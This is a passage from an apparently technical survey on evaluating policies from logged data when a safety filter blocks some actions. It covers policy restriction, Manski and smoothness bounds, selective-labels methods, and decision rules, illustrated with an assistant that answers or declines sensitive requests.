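Sachdeva and colleagues compared these approaches on two datasets for which they knew the reward of every action. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes. The policy named each picture's class and earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The old policy was a briefly trained network that was right 57% of the time. In the credit-card data, 20 features of each transaction served as the context and 8 others as the rewards of eight actions. To create gaps, the researchers made the old policies more decisive and then set every propensity below 0.01 to zero.

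They also tested two kinds of *imputation*, which add an assumed reward for unsupported actions to the IPS estimate. Conservative imputation uses the lowest possible reward, and regression imputation uses a model's prediction.

| Method | Result as support shrank |
|---|---|
| Plain IPS | Got worse, and suffered badly when rewards ran from −1 to 0 |
| Action restriction | Poor, and gained least from more data |
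| Conservative imputation | Usually better than action restriction, but levelled off with more data |
| Regression imputation | Usually better than conservative imputation |
| Direct method | Good on both datasets |
| Doubly robust | Among the best on both |
| Policy restriction | Among the best on both, including with rewards from −1 to 0 |

Policy restriction reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 43% of actions were unsupported, and still reached 84.7% when 81% were. In both cases, the constant was chosen using MinSup.

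The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers gave the regression model fewer input features. The direct method, regression imputation and the doubly robust estimator all did substantially worse. Policy restriction uses no regression, so its results stayed the same. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction mainly for this reason, and because κ gives the operator explicit control over risk.

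Action restriction may do better with a good safety filter than it did on CIFAR-10. Its estimates have no bias from missing support, so Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it did badly because it often removed the best actions. That is plausible when a mediocre classifier decides which actions to drop, but a good safety filter should remove fewer of the best ones. The penalty for a mistake also matters. A wrong label in CIFAR-10 earns a reward of 0, whereas an unsafe answer may do lasting harm, which makes a method that occasionally tries unsupported actions much less attractive.

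Unsupported actions can be worth taking. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reports experiments with ten actions, three of which were unsupported in each task. It notes that some of the three were the best choice, and that a model could infer this from the structure shared between tasks. A penalty on all unsupported actions discourages these good actions as well as harmful ones. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) adds that a reward model can still be fitted for an action missing only in some contexts, because the log contains it in others. In the running example, answering is such an action, but the only evidence about it comes from routine requests.

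### When a smaller question is good enough

The main objection to these methods is that they answer a different question from the original one. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that results for a changed population may be less useful to policymakers. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, add that the remaining population is often hard to describe, and propose bounds on the original quantity instead. The objection is stronger for a safety evaluation, because the discarded cases are the risky ones. If answering sensitive requests earns no reward, A's value is 0.69, but trimming gives an estimate of 0.8, the same as for B.

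The usual reply is that it is better to answer a smaller question correctly than a larger one wrongly. Crump and colleagues argue more modestly for reporting the precise estimate for part of the population alongside the imprecise one for the whole. They also note that a narrow estimate may show that a treatment harms somebody. But it can't show that a treatment is harmless, which is what a safety evaluation usually has to establish.

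Which argument applies depends on the decision. If an operator is choosing among policies that will all stay behind the same filter, nothing relevant is missing, and A and B are equally good. The analyst should apply the filter's real rule to each policy. Action restriction rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions, as a mask does, but many filters use a fallback instead. For example, suppose a policy proposes full answers, partial answers and refusals with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that partial answers earn 0.6 and refusals 0.5. If the filter blocks full answers, rescaling gives a value of 0.56, but replacing full answers with refusals gives 0.53.

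Trimming and overlap weights suit decisions about cases where the old system could have taken either action, such as whether the assistant should stop declining routine requests. Multiplying the odds suits a gradual change in how often the assistant answers. Clipping suits actions that are rare but present in the log. Policy restriction suits training a new policy when the operator can tolerate a small, known amount of exposure to untested actions.

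None of these methods can tell an operator whether to remove the filter, because that depends on q.

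## Bounding the outcomes of actions that were never run

An analyst can also keep the original question and answer it with a range. *Partial identification* means finding every policy value consistent with the log and a set of stated assumptions. A range is less precise than a single figure, but it doesn't depend on a hidden guess about the blocked actions. The bounds here apply to hard blocks, where the propensity is exactly zero. If a few risky actions got through, other methods can use their outcomes.

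### Bounds from the reward scale

A policy's value is the sum of a part S from supported actions and a part from unsupported ones:

V(π) = S + average over x of [ Σ_{a: π₀(a | x) = 0} π(a | x) · r(x, a) ]

IPS estimates S, and the rewards in the second part can't lie outside the reward scale. If the scale runs from r_min to r_max and D is the unsupported share, then

S + D · r_min ≤ V(π) ≤ S + D · r_max

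The width of this interval is D · (r_max − r_min). For policy A, S is 0.69 and D is 0.1, so if rewards range from 0 to 1, its value lies between 0.69 and 0.79. These limits are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. According to Susmann and colleagues, James Robins had derived them independently in 1989.

A longer log would make S and D more precise, but the interval would stay just as wide. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Narrowing the interval requires either an assumption that links unsupported actions to supported ones or data from a new policy that sometimes takes the unsupported actions.

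Unlike the IPS estimate, the interval does not depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. On a scale from −1 to 0, A's interval runs from −0.31 to −0.21, and adding 1 back gives 0.69 to 0.79 again. The interval also rules out impossible estimates, such as the additive regression's 0.80.

When the values of two policies depend on the same unknown, bounding their difference is better than comparing their intervals. Policy C, which answers every request, is worth 0.64 + 0.2q, or between 0.64 and 0.84. Comparing this interval with A's suggests that C could be better or worse than A by as much as 0.15. But q is the same for both policies, so C's value minus A's is 0.1q − 0.05, which is between −0.05 and 0.05.

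### The worst imaginable harm

Now suppose that a harmful answer can have a value as low as −5. Then q can be anything from −5 to 1, and A's interval becomes 0.19 to 0.79, six times as wide as before, although the log and the policy are the same. How informative the bound is therefore depends on how bad the analyst assumes a harmful answer can be.

The lower end of 0.19 applies only if every answer to a sensitive request does the greatest possible harm. An operator who can justify a limit on how often that happens gets a much higher lower bound. If at most one answer in 100 scores −5 and the rest score at least 0, q is at least −0.05 and A's value is at least 0.685.

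Some harms have no obvious maximum. Susmann and colleagues point out that a limit on how likely extreme outcomes are can replace a limit on their size, though it is still an assumption about answers that nobody has seen. If the probability of a harm greater than t is below 1/t² for every t above some number b, the average harm is at most b + 1/b. With b = 1, q is at least −2 and A is worth at least 0.49.

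### Adding assumptions one at a time

Each further assumption narrows the interval, and the analyst can show what each one contributes:

| Assumption about answers to sensitive requests | Range of q | Value of A | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They earn between −5 and 1 | −5 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.79 | Unclear |
| They earn between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.79 | Unclear |
| They are also no better than answers to routine requests | 0 to 0.8 | 0.69 to 0.77 | Unclear |
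| They are also no better than declining | 0 to 0.5 | 0.69 to 0.74 | B, or a tie |

Most people would probably accept the third assumption, but it lowers the upper end by only 0.02. The fourth settles the choice in favor of B, but the filter was built on that assumption, so an analyst who uses it to judge the filter has assumed the conclusion. The opposite assumption, that answering is at least as good as declining, would settle the choice in favor of A.

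The third assumption is an example of *monotonicity*, which here means the reward for answering never rises as requests get riskier. Manski developed bounds from such assumptions in 1997, and again with John Pepper in 2000. Khan and colleagues show how to use them in off-policy evaluation, for instance when higher medical risk scores are expected to go with worse outcomes.

When a filter blocks every request above a risk threshold, every blocked request is riskier than every answered one. Under monotonicity, meaning that reward does not increase with risk, the recorded rewards give an upper bound on the missing rewards, but not the lower bound that a safety evaluation mostly needs.

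Strong enough assumptions give a single value instead of a range. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows which restrictions on outcomes make an average effect identifiable even when overlap fails for a large part of the population. One familiar assumption that is strong enough is that the reward function is exactly linear, as Tran-The and colleagues assume.

### Smoothness

Khan and colleagues concentrate on an assumption of intermediate strength, which is that similar contexts have similar average rewards. For an action a, the *Lipschitz condition* is

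|r(x₁, a) − r(x₂, a)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a distance between contexts and the constant L limits how fast the average reward can change. Individual outcomes can still be as noisy as they like.

The lower bound on the missing part of the value comes from a linear program. It chooses a reward tᵢ for action a in each logged context xᵢ so as to

minimise (1/n) · Σ_{i: π₀(a | xᵢ) = 0} π(a | xᵢ) · tᵢ

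subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair, and tᵢ = r̂(xᵢ, a) wherever a has support.

Here r̂ is a regression fitted to the logged rewards. The program finds the lowest rewards that are smooth and agree with r̂ wherever there are data. Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound.

With n contexts there are about n²/2 smoothness constraints, and a general solver could need time proportional to n⁵. But Khan and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple form:

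lowest tᵢ = the largest value of r̂(xⱼ, a) − L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over supported contexts j

highest tᵢ = the smallest value of r̂(xⱼ, a) + L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over supported contexts j

Each supported context limits the reward in each blocked one, and the tightest limit applies. Blocked contexts add nothing to each other's limits, because a route through another blocked context is never shorter than the direct route, so the computation time grows only as n². The analyst can still skip comparisons between blocked contexts when restricting the limits to the reward scale, but not always when adding monotonicity.

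Suppose the filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks answers above 0.5. The routine requests are split equally among scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and answers to them earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. (The average is 0.8, as before.) Half of the sensitive requests score 0.6 and the other half 0.8. If L is 1, an answer at 0.6 is 0.1 away from the nearest recorded answers, which earn 0.7, so it earns between 0.6 and 0.8. An answer at 0.8 is 0.3 away, so it earns between 0.4 and 1.

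| L | Reward at score 0.6 | Reward at score 0.8 | Range of q | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.705 to 0.79 |
| 7 or more | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

A is at least as good as B if L is at most 1. Adding monotonicity would cap the missing rewards at 0.7 and A's value at 0.76. Smoothness can also make the lower bound independent of the worst possible reward. With L = 2, the lower bound would be 0.72 even if an answer's reward could be as low as −5.

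That result relies heavily on the assumption that harm grows gradually across the safety filter's threshold, and there is some reason to doubt it. A request just below the threshold may ask for background on a dangerous procedure, while one just above it asks for the missing step. The harm could then jump at the threshold.

### Tests on yeast and news data

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on two datasets where they knew the missing outcomes. The first was a yeast classification dataset with 1,299 cases in four classes. The target policy picked a class using the probabilities from a logistic regression and earned 1 if it was right. The logging policy did the same, except that it never picked a class with a probability below 0.05. The table shows how often the bounds contained the target policy's true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

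| L | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75.0% | 99.2% |

With L = 2 and 10,000 records, the fitted regression was steeper than L allows in 89% of samples, and the program then has no solution. The analyst can see from this that L is too low even where there are data. The bounds in the last row assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which was certainly true, but they missed the true value in a quarter of the small samples because they do not allow for sampling error.

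An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues does allow for this, and its intervals were 43–58% wider in a related test. The method was meant for choosing policies rather than evaluating a particular one.

The second dataset covered one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site picked its featured article at random. The researchers simulated a more careful logging policy that showed only the more promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. This left 10,086 visits. They then evaluated policies that showed the full range of articles to some of the users who seemed unlikely to click.

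The policy with the largest gap lacked overlap for 16.8% of visits, and the policy with the smallest gap for 4.3%. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for the first policy and 91.5% narrower for the second. A regression without bounds overestimated the click rates. At higher values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the fully randomised data, which an operator with a real filter would not have.

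### Bounds on treatment effects

Susmann and colleagues use the range of possible rewards to bound the average effect of one action relative to another. Their method treats an action's outcome as unknown wherever the action's propensity is at or below a threshold c, so it covers rare actions as well as impossible ones. With rewards from 0 to 1, the width of the interval is the share of cases in which either action is that rare. The bounds apply to the average over all cases, including those that trimming would drop.

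Such bounds can settle a comparison even when a filter blocks an action completely. In the running example, always answering is worth 0.64 + 0.2q and always declining is worth 0.26. The difference lies between 0.38 and 0.58, so answering everything is better than declining everything for any q from 0 to 1. (With a possible harm of −5, the lower end would be −0.62 and the comparison would be open again.)

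A higher threshold c widens the bounds but reduces sampling error, because the estimate no longer relies on a few records with very large weights. An analyst who tried many thresholds and reported the narrowest interval would overstate the certainty. Susmann and colleagues therefore enlarge the margin of error to account for the search. With 162 combinations of settings, the multiplier on the standard error rose only from 1.96 to about 2.1.

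The method was applied to data on 5,735 hospital patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The usual doubly robust confidence interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible effect. The bounds were −0.10 to −0.03, so the procedure appears to have lowered survival by 3 to 10 percentage points, provided that the 72 recorded characteristics account for all confounding. The bounds were this narrow because very few patients had extreme propensities. If a filter blocks an action in a fifth of all cases, the bounds on that action's effect can't be narrower than 0.2.

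Simulations gave similar results. In samples of 1,000 that contained at least one weight above 100, the bounds detected a real effect essentially every time, while the standard method detected it in 31%. In samples of 100 drawn without that condition, the standard method did better, detecting the effect in 51% of samples compared with 34% for the bounds.

### Bounds on changes of dose

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothness bounds to actions that are quantities. A *modified treatment policy* changes each person's existing dose by a rule, such as cutting it by 20%. Smoothness bounds also work for a filter that caps a vehicle's speed at 50. If driving at 50 earns a reward of 0.7 and the reward can change by at most 0.02 per unit of speed, driving at 55 earns between 0.6 and 0.8.

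The method first marks out a region of doses and personal characteristics that the data cover well. It then compares each point outside the region with a single point inside it, called an *anchor*. Choosing the nearest anchor gives the narrowest bounds possible with one anchor, but Khan and colleagues use all the anchors at once, which can give narrower bounds. The nearest anchors all lie on the region's edge, where there are too few data for standard confidence intervals. Koo and colleagues solve this by moving each anchor slightly inwards, which widens the bounds a little.

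Their example is a study of pesticides and high blood pressure among 259 mothers in California. Exposures to different pesticides were correlated, so cutting all seven classes by up to 20% left at least 97% of the resulting combinations of exposures inside the region. Cutting only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, put a quarter of the combinations outside the region at a 5% cut and nearly half at 20%.

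A standard analysis found a protective effect for every size of neonicotinoid cut. Its estimates also seemed more certain for larger cuts, although those depended more on extrapolation. The bounds rested on the assumption that the probability of high blood pressure changes by at most 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance. They included zero for cuts of 5% or more. However, the researchers built the region from the full sample, which their theory doesn't cover. The version their theory does cover gave intervals 4 to 28 times as wide.

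### Choosing the smoothness constant

The analyst can't learn L from the log, because L has to hold where there are no records. The log gives only a minimum for L, the steepest slope of the fitted regression between supported contexts. Khan and colleagues advise deciding what a policy has to achieve, finding the largest L for which the bounds guarantee it, and then judging whether that L is plausible, rather than fixing L in advance. In the Yahoo example, they could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5% for one policy if L was at most 0.5.

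In the risk-score example, A is at least as good as B for any L up to 1. The recorded rewards fall by 0.5 per unit of risk, so the choice depends on whether answers could get worse more than twice as fast above the threshold as below it. People who know the requests can discuss that question, unlike a bare estimate of 0.77.

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, also raise L until the conclusion fails, then compare that value with the slopes in the covered region. Because a few noisy pairs can produce extreme slopes, they take a high percentile of the slopes between each case and all the others, then use the largest of these percentiles.

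They tried this on data from 539 people in a randomised trial of bonuses for finding work, which they used to create artificial datasets with poor overlap. As overlap got worse, the confidence interval from a trimmed analysis stopped containing the trial's result. With L at the 80th percentile, the bounds contained the part of the effect that trimming had left out.

If L is too low, the intervals are too narrow. In simulations by Koo and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time when L was half the correct constant. This coverage dropped to 93% when L was a quarter of the correct constant, and it was below 95% in four of the six settings. Coverage fell as low as 60% for intervals that ignored the lack of overlap, and larger samples did not steadily improve it.

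These results suggest that a moderate error in L does little harm. But in the simulations, outcomes followed the same formula inside and outside the covered region. A filter's threshold is usually set where someone expected outcomes to get worse, so slopes below it may predict slopes above it poorly. For a safety filter, it seems wise to accept a conclusion only if it still holds when L is several times the steepest recorded slope.

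The bounds depend on the choice of distance as much as on the constant. Khan and colleagues warn that when there are very many features, most contexts are far apart and the bounds become loose. With text, a general measure of similarity may also place a harmless request next to a dangerous one that differs by a single word. A distance based on the filter's own risk score avoids both problems, but only if requests with similar scores would cause similar harm.

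### Confidence intervals for bounds

Bounds calculated from a log have sampling error, so each end needs a margin. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in both directions, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side. Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that bounds can do with less. If the two bounds are far apart, the true value can be close to only one of them, so only one kind of miss is a real danger and 1.645 standard errors are enough. In general, the multiplier c solves

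Φ(c + Δ / s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Δ is the distance between the bounds, s is the larger of their standard errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is zero, c is 1.96, and as Δ grows, c falls towards 1.645.

With 10,000 requests, the standard error for A is about 0.005, and the interval runs from 0.682 to 0.798. With a million requests, it runs from 0.689 to 0.791. More data shrinks the margins around the bounds toward zero, but the bounds themselves stay 0.1 apart.

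The Imbens–Manski interval contains the policy's true value 95% of the time. An interval must be wider to contain the whole range between the bounds 95% of the time. Koo and colleagues report this wider interval because they also search over several settings.

Smoothness bounds are harder to estimate because they depend on the regression at particular points, not just on averages. Khan and colleagues prove that with d features, the mean squared error of the bound can't in general shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). With five features, halving that error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with twice as much for Manski bounds. The usual formulas for confidence intervals don't apply when the error shrinks this slowly, and Khan and colleagues leave open how to construct the intervals.

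### Many steps

The bounds widen quickly when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of choosing a blocked action at each step of a conversation, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. After the first blocked action, the data don't show how the conversation would have continued, so all later rewards are unknown too. Over ten steps, an average of 4.1 rewards are unknown, and the Manski bounds cover 41% of the possible range, compared with 10% for a single step. Over 100 steps, they cover 91%.

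Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, narrow such intervals with assumptions about the value function. They start from a set of candidate value functions q (not the q of the running example) and a set of candidate weights w, and calculate

L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + average over the log of w(s, a) · [ r + γ · q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ]

The first term is the predicted value of the starting state s₀ under policy π. The second term corrects this prediction using the recorded rewards. When q is the true value function, L(w, q) equals the policy's true value for any weights w. So if the true function is among the candidates, the lowest and highest values of L(w, q) over all candidates bound the policy's true value, and the analyst can look for the weights that bring these bounds closest together.

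The interval is also valid if the candidate weights include the correct ones, even if all the value functions are wrong. But correct weights don't exist when a policy takes blocked actions. Jiang and Huang therefore treat missing coverage as a case of wrong weights, so the interval's validity then depends on the value functions alone. They warn that nobody can verify the condition on the value functions from the data.

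When states are separate and each is either fully known or fully unknown, choosing the policy with the highest lower bound amounts to assuming that every unknown state earns the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount of 0.9, such a state is worth 0. Choosing by the upper bound assumes the highest reward forever, which makes the same state worth 10 and leads the policy to explore it. Jiang and Huang recommend the lower bound for using a policy and the upper bound for collecting new data. Behind a safety filter, however, the upper bound would favour exactly the actions that the filter blocks.

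In a test on a simulated cart and pole, intervals from small samples often missed the true value because the method ignores sampling error. After the researchers added margins by resampling the data, the intervals always contained the true value. Khan and colleagues prefer their own bounds when the logging policy is known, because the bounds don't require a correct model of the outcomes and are much easier to compute. But their method covers only single decisions.

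### Choosing a policy from an interval

When intervals overlap, the choice depends on a decision rule as well as on the data. The *worst-case* rule picks the policy with the highest lower bound. *Minimax regret* looks at how far each policy could fall short of the best available one, and picks the policy for which this largest shortfall is smallest. With rewards from 0 to 1, the two rules disagree:

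| Policy | Value if q = 0 | Value if q = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (declines all sensitive requests) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| A (answers half) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| C (answers all) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The worst-case rule picks B here, as it does whenever q could be below 0.5, so with Manski bounds alone it can never lead to loosening the filter. Minimax regret picks A, because answering half of the requests limits the loss whether q is high or low.

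If the reward for an answer can be as low as −5, A's largest regret rises to 0.55 and C's to 1.10, so minimax regret also selects B. If the operator could choose any fraction of sensitive requests to answer, the rule would still favour answering one in twelve. Some operators would find that unacceptable when the harm is serious, whatever the regret. The rule's result also depends on which policies are compared. Without C, and with rewards from 0 to 1 again, A and B each have a largest regret of 0.05, so they tie.

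Worst-case reasoning seems right for severe or irreversible harm, and minimax regret seems right when needless refusals and bad answers are about equally harmful. The operator should pick the rule before seeing the intervals.

The operator can also wait for better evidence before deciding, but the old system keeps running in the meantime, and here it earns only 0.692. B earns 0.74 for every possible q, so the operator can switch to B at once and postpone only the choice about sensitive requests.

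## Bounding results when some risky actions got through

Many filters stop only some of the actions that look risky. For example, a human reviewer may let the assistant answer one sensitive request and block the answer to another with the same risk score. The log then contains outcomes for some risky actions, so an analyst can often get narrower bounds than if the filter had blocked them all. But the reviewer may have had reasons that the log doesn't show, in which case the answers that got through are not a fair sample of all the answers the assistant proposed.

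### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this problem its name. The standard example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that never entered the record. Similarly, lenders see results only for the loans they approve, and a loan officer who has met the applicant may have noticed things that aren't in the file.

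Suppose reviewers now handle the sensitive requests in the running example. Each answer is either harmless (a reward of 1) or harmful (a reward of 0), so q is the share of answers that would be harmless. All the requests have the same recorded risk score, but the reviewers also read the earlier conversation, which the log omits.

| Earlier conversation | Share of sensitive requests | Answers that would do harm | Answers the reviewer lets through |
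|---|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 sensitive requests, 400 get an answer, and 80 of those answers do harm (20%). Of the 600 blocked answers, 220 would have done harm (37%). The answers that got through are safer than the blocked ones, even at the same recorded risk, because the reviewer chose them partly for signs of safety that the log doesn't record. An analyst who applied the 20% to all sensitive requests would estimate q as 0.8, but it is 0.7. Importance weights don't help, because the propensity estimated from the log is 0.4 for every request, while the true propensities are 0.6 and 0.2.

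But people don't always use hidden information well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used bail data and found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. So an analyst can't assume even the direction of the bias.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, avoids guessing the missing outcomes by using differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose the operator assigns sensitive requests to reviewers at random, 1,000 each. The strict reviewer from the example lets through 400 answers, 80 of them harmful. A lenient reviewer lets through 600, of which 120 are harmful.

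To test a new risk model, the analyst takes the 600 answers that the lenient reviewer let through and removes the 200 that the model scores as riskiest. This leaves 400, as many as the strict reviewer let through. If 50 of them did harm, the model's harm rate is 5% of all requests, compared with the strict reviewer's 8%. Every outcome in this comparison was observed, and because requests were assigned to reviewers at random, the two sets of requests should be alike even in ways that nobody recorded.

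Contraction assumes that the model would also block the 400 answers that the lenient reviewer blocked, so in effect it tests the reviewer and the model working together. A model running alone might let through some of those 400 answers, and their outcomes are unknown. Contraction also can't estimate what would happen if more than 60% of answers were let through, because no reviewer let through that many. The result depends heavily on the most lenient reviewer's caseload, so it will be noisy if that reviewer handled few requests.

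*The Selective Labels Problem* reports that contraction was useful for comparing human decisions with predictions in data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The operator of a safety filter could apply contraction without reviewers by running two versions of an automatic filter with different thresholds and assigning requests to them at random.

### Bounds from several reviewers

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, regard contraction as a heuristic and treat the choice of reviewer as an *instrumental variable*, which affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Random assignment makes the choice of reviewer a good instrument because every reviewer's requests then have the same true harm rate, apart from chance.

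Each reviewer's records therefore give Manski bounds on the same harm rate. The lower bound is the share of requests with a harmful answer on record, and the upper bound is that share plus the share blocked. The analyst takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The table adds a careless reviewer who lets through 500 answers.

| Reviewer | Let through, of 1,000 | Harmful among those | Range for the overall harm rate |
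|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 80 | 8% to 68% |
| Lenient | 600 | 120 | 12% to 52% |
| Careless | 500 | 160 | 16% to 66% |
| All three combined | – | – | 16% to 52% |

The careless reviewer's mistakes improve the lower bound. Policy A, which answers half of the sensitive requests, is better than B if the harm rate is below 50%, so these bounds only just fail to show which policy is better. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the data and the same assumptions cannot give a narrower range.

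A single number requires much more. With two reviewers, the formula in the paper comes down to the extra harm per extra answer let through:

harm rate = (120 − 80) / (600 − 400) = 20%

The true rate is 30%. The formula is correct if the hidden information changes every reviewer's chance of letting an answer through by the same number of percentage points. That condition fails here. The strict reviewer lets through 60% of answers after unremarkable conversations and 20% after suspicious ones, a gap of 40 points, while the lenient reviewer lets through 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 points. If the lenient reviewer's rates were 80% and 40%, they would let through 140 harmful answers, and the formula would give exactly 30%. Chen and colleagues consider conditions of this kind too strong for most real uses.

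Their experiments also favor the bounds. They took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers with different habits, and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers would have refused. Classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within the bounds were more accurate than classifiers that relied on the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's condition. The formula probably did worse because it relies on a ratio of two small differences, which is hard to estimate. Weighting by propensities based on the recorded features did about as badly as making no correction.

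Differences between reviewers don't help with requests that all of them block. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail, so we can't assume that every case had a real chance of release. The paper suggests learning from the experts' agreement by treating cases they consistently reject as bad outcomes. This may be reasonable for training a cautious model, but using it to judge a filter assumes the answer, because every unanimous block would count as correct.

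### Limiting the odds of harm

If there is only one reviewer, or nobody assigned requests at random, the analyst can assume a limit on how different the blocked cases are. The usual way is to work with *odds*, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of harm in the blocked cases may be at most G times the odds in the cases that got through, and at least 1/G times. If p is the observed harm rate, the hidden rate then lies between

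p / (p + G · (1 − p)) and G · p / (1 − p + G · p)

In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) gives the example of a 50% observed rate and G = 2. The observed odds are 1, so the hidden odds lie between 1/2 and 2, and the hidden rate between 1/3 and 2/3. Setting G to 1 means assuming that the log contains everything relevant.

The next table applies the limit to the strict reviewer's log, in which 40% of the sensitive requests got an answer and 20% of those answers did harm.

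| G | Harm rate of blocked answers | q | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.762 to 0.775 |
| 3 | 8% to 43% | 0.66 to 0.87 | 0.756 to 0.777 |
| 5 | 5% to 56% | 0.59 to 0.89 | 0.749 to 0.779 |
| 10 | 2% to 71% | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.739 to 0.781 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.32 to 0.92 | 0.722 to 0.782 |

Policy B is worth 0.74, so A is better unless the odds of harm are more than 9.3 times as high for blocked answers as for the others. People who know what the reviewers look at could discuss whether such a large factor is plausible. The true factor in the example is 2.3, so an analyst who chose G = 2 would have reported a range for q that excludes the true value of 0.7.

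Analysts can't determine the right G from the log, but they can get a rough guide by leaving out a recorded feature that reviewers are known to use, such as account history, and measuring how much the odds then differ between groups with different histories. If such an important feature changes the odds by a factor of 2, a hidden one is unlikely to change them by a factor of 10.

The formula can mislead when harm is rare. If none of the answers that got through did harm, p is 0, and the formula gives a hidden harm rate of 0 however large G is. Mansouri notes that this is a substantive restriction. Even if 40 answers got through and all were harmless, the true harm rate among such answers could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper limit). With p = 7% and G = 5, the hidden rate could be 28%, so an analyst should use the upper limit for p instead of the observed zero.

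The method also needs some observed outcomes in every context, because otherwise there are no odds to multiply. It therefore doesn't cover hard blocks, which need the bounds for zero propensity.

Econometricians have an older approach that models the decision and the outcome together. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) gives a version in which a case gets through if a score based on recorded features exceeds a hidden random term. The case's outcome depends on another score and another hidden term. The two hidden terms may be related, so the model allows for a reviewer who knows things the log doesn't record. The method estimates the decision model, then compares cases with similar scores to remove the effect of selection. It doesn't assume that the hidden terms follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, but it does assume they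 are independent of all the recorded features. That is hard to believe for a safety filter, because suspicious conversations are probably more common for some topics than for others.

### When the average hides the worst errors

The bounds so far have been on averages, but an operator may care more about the largest errors, such as those of the model that predicts whether an answer will do harm. A common measure of a single prediction's error is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A model that predicts a 2% chance of harm has a loss of 0.0004 if the answer is harmless and 0.96 if it is harmful.

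*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.25 every time, so its average loss and CVaR are both 0.25. In a loan experiment in *Hidden Tails*, fitted models had a much lower average loss, about 0.135, but a much higher CVaR, about 0.86 for the worst 5% of predictions.

Missing outcomes matter more when measuring a model's worst cases, because a few of them can completely change the result. Mansouri gives an extreme example in which the log has outcomes for a quarter of a population, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so they have the same error rate on the log. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the error rate on the worst half of predictions is 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. If all the hidden outcomes are 1, the two rates are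 reversed.

With β for the share of cases in the tail and L for the loss, CVaR is

the minimum over η of [ η + (1/β) · average of max(L − η, 0) ]

where η is a cutoff that separates the worst cases from the rest. To find the highest CVaR compatible with the log and G, Mansouri gives each hidden case the highest permitted probability of whichever outcome has the larger loss. The larger loss stays at least as large whatever the cutoff, so the same choice is the worst one for every η, and only a search for the best cutoff remains. The lowest CVaR comes from the opposite choice. The paper proves that the bounds are *sharp*, meaning that some set of hidden outcomes produces each end of the range and every value in between.

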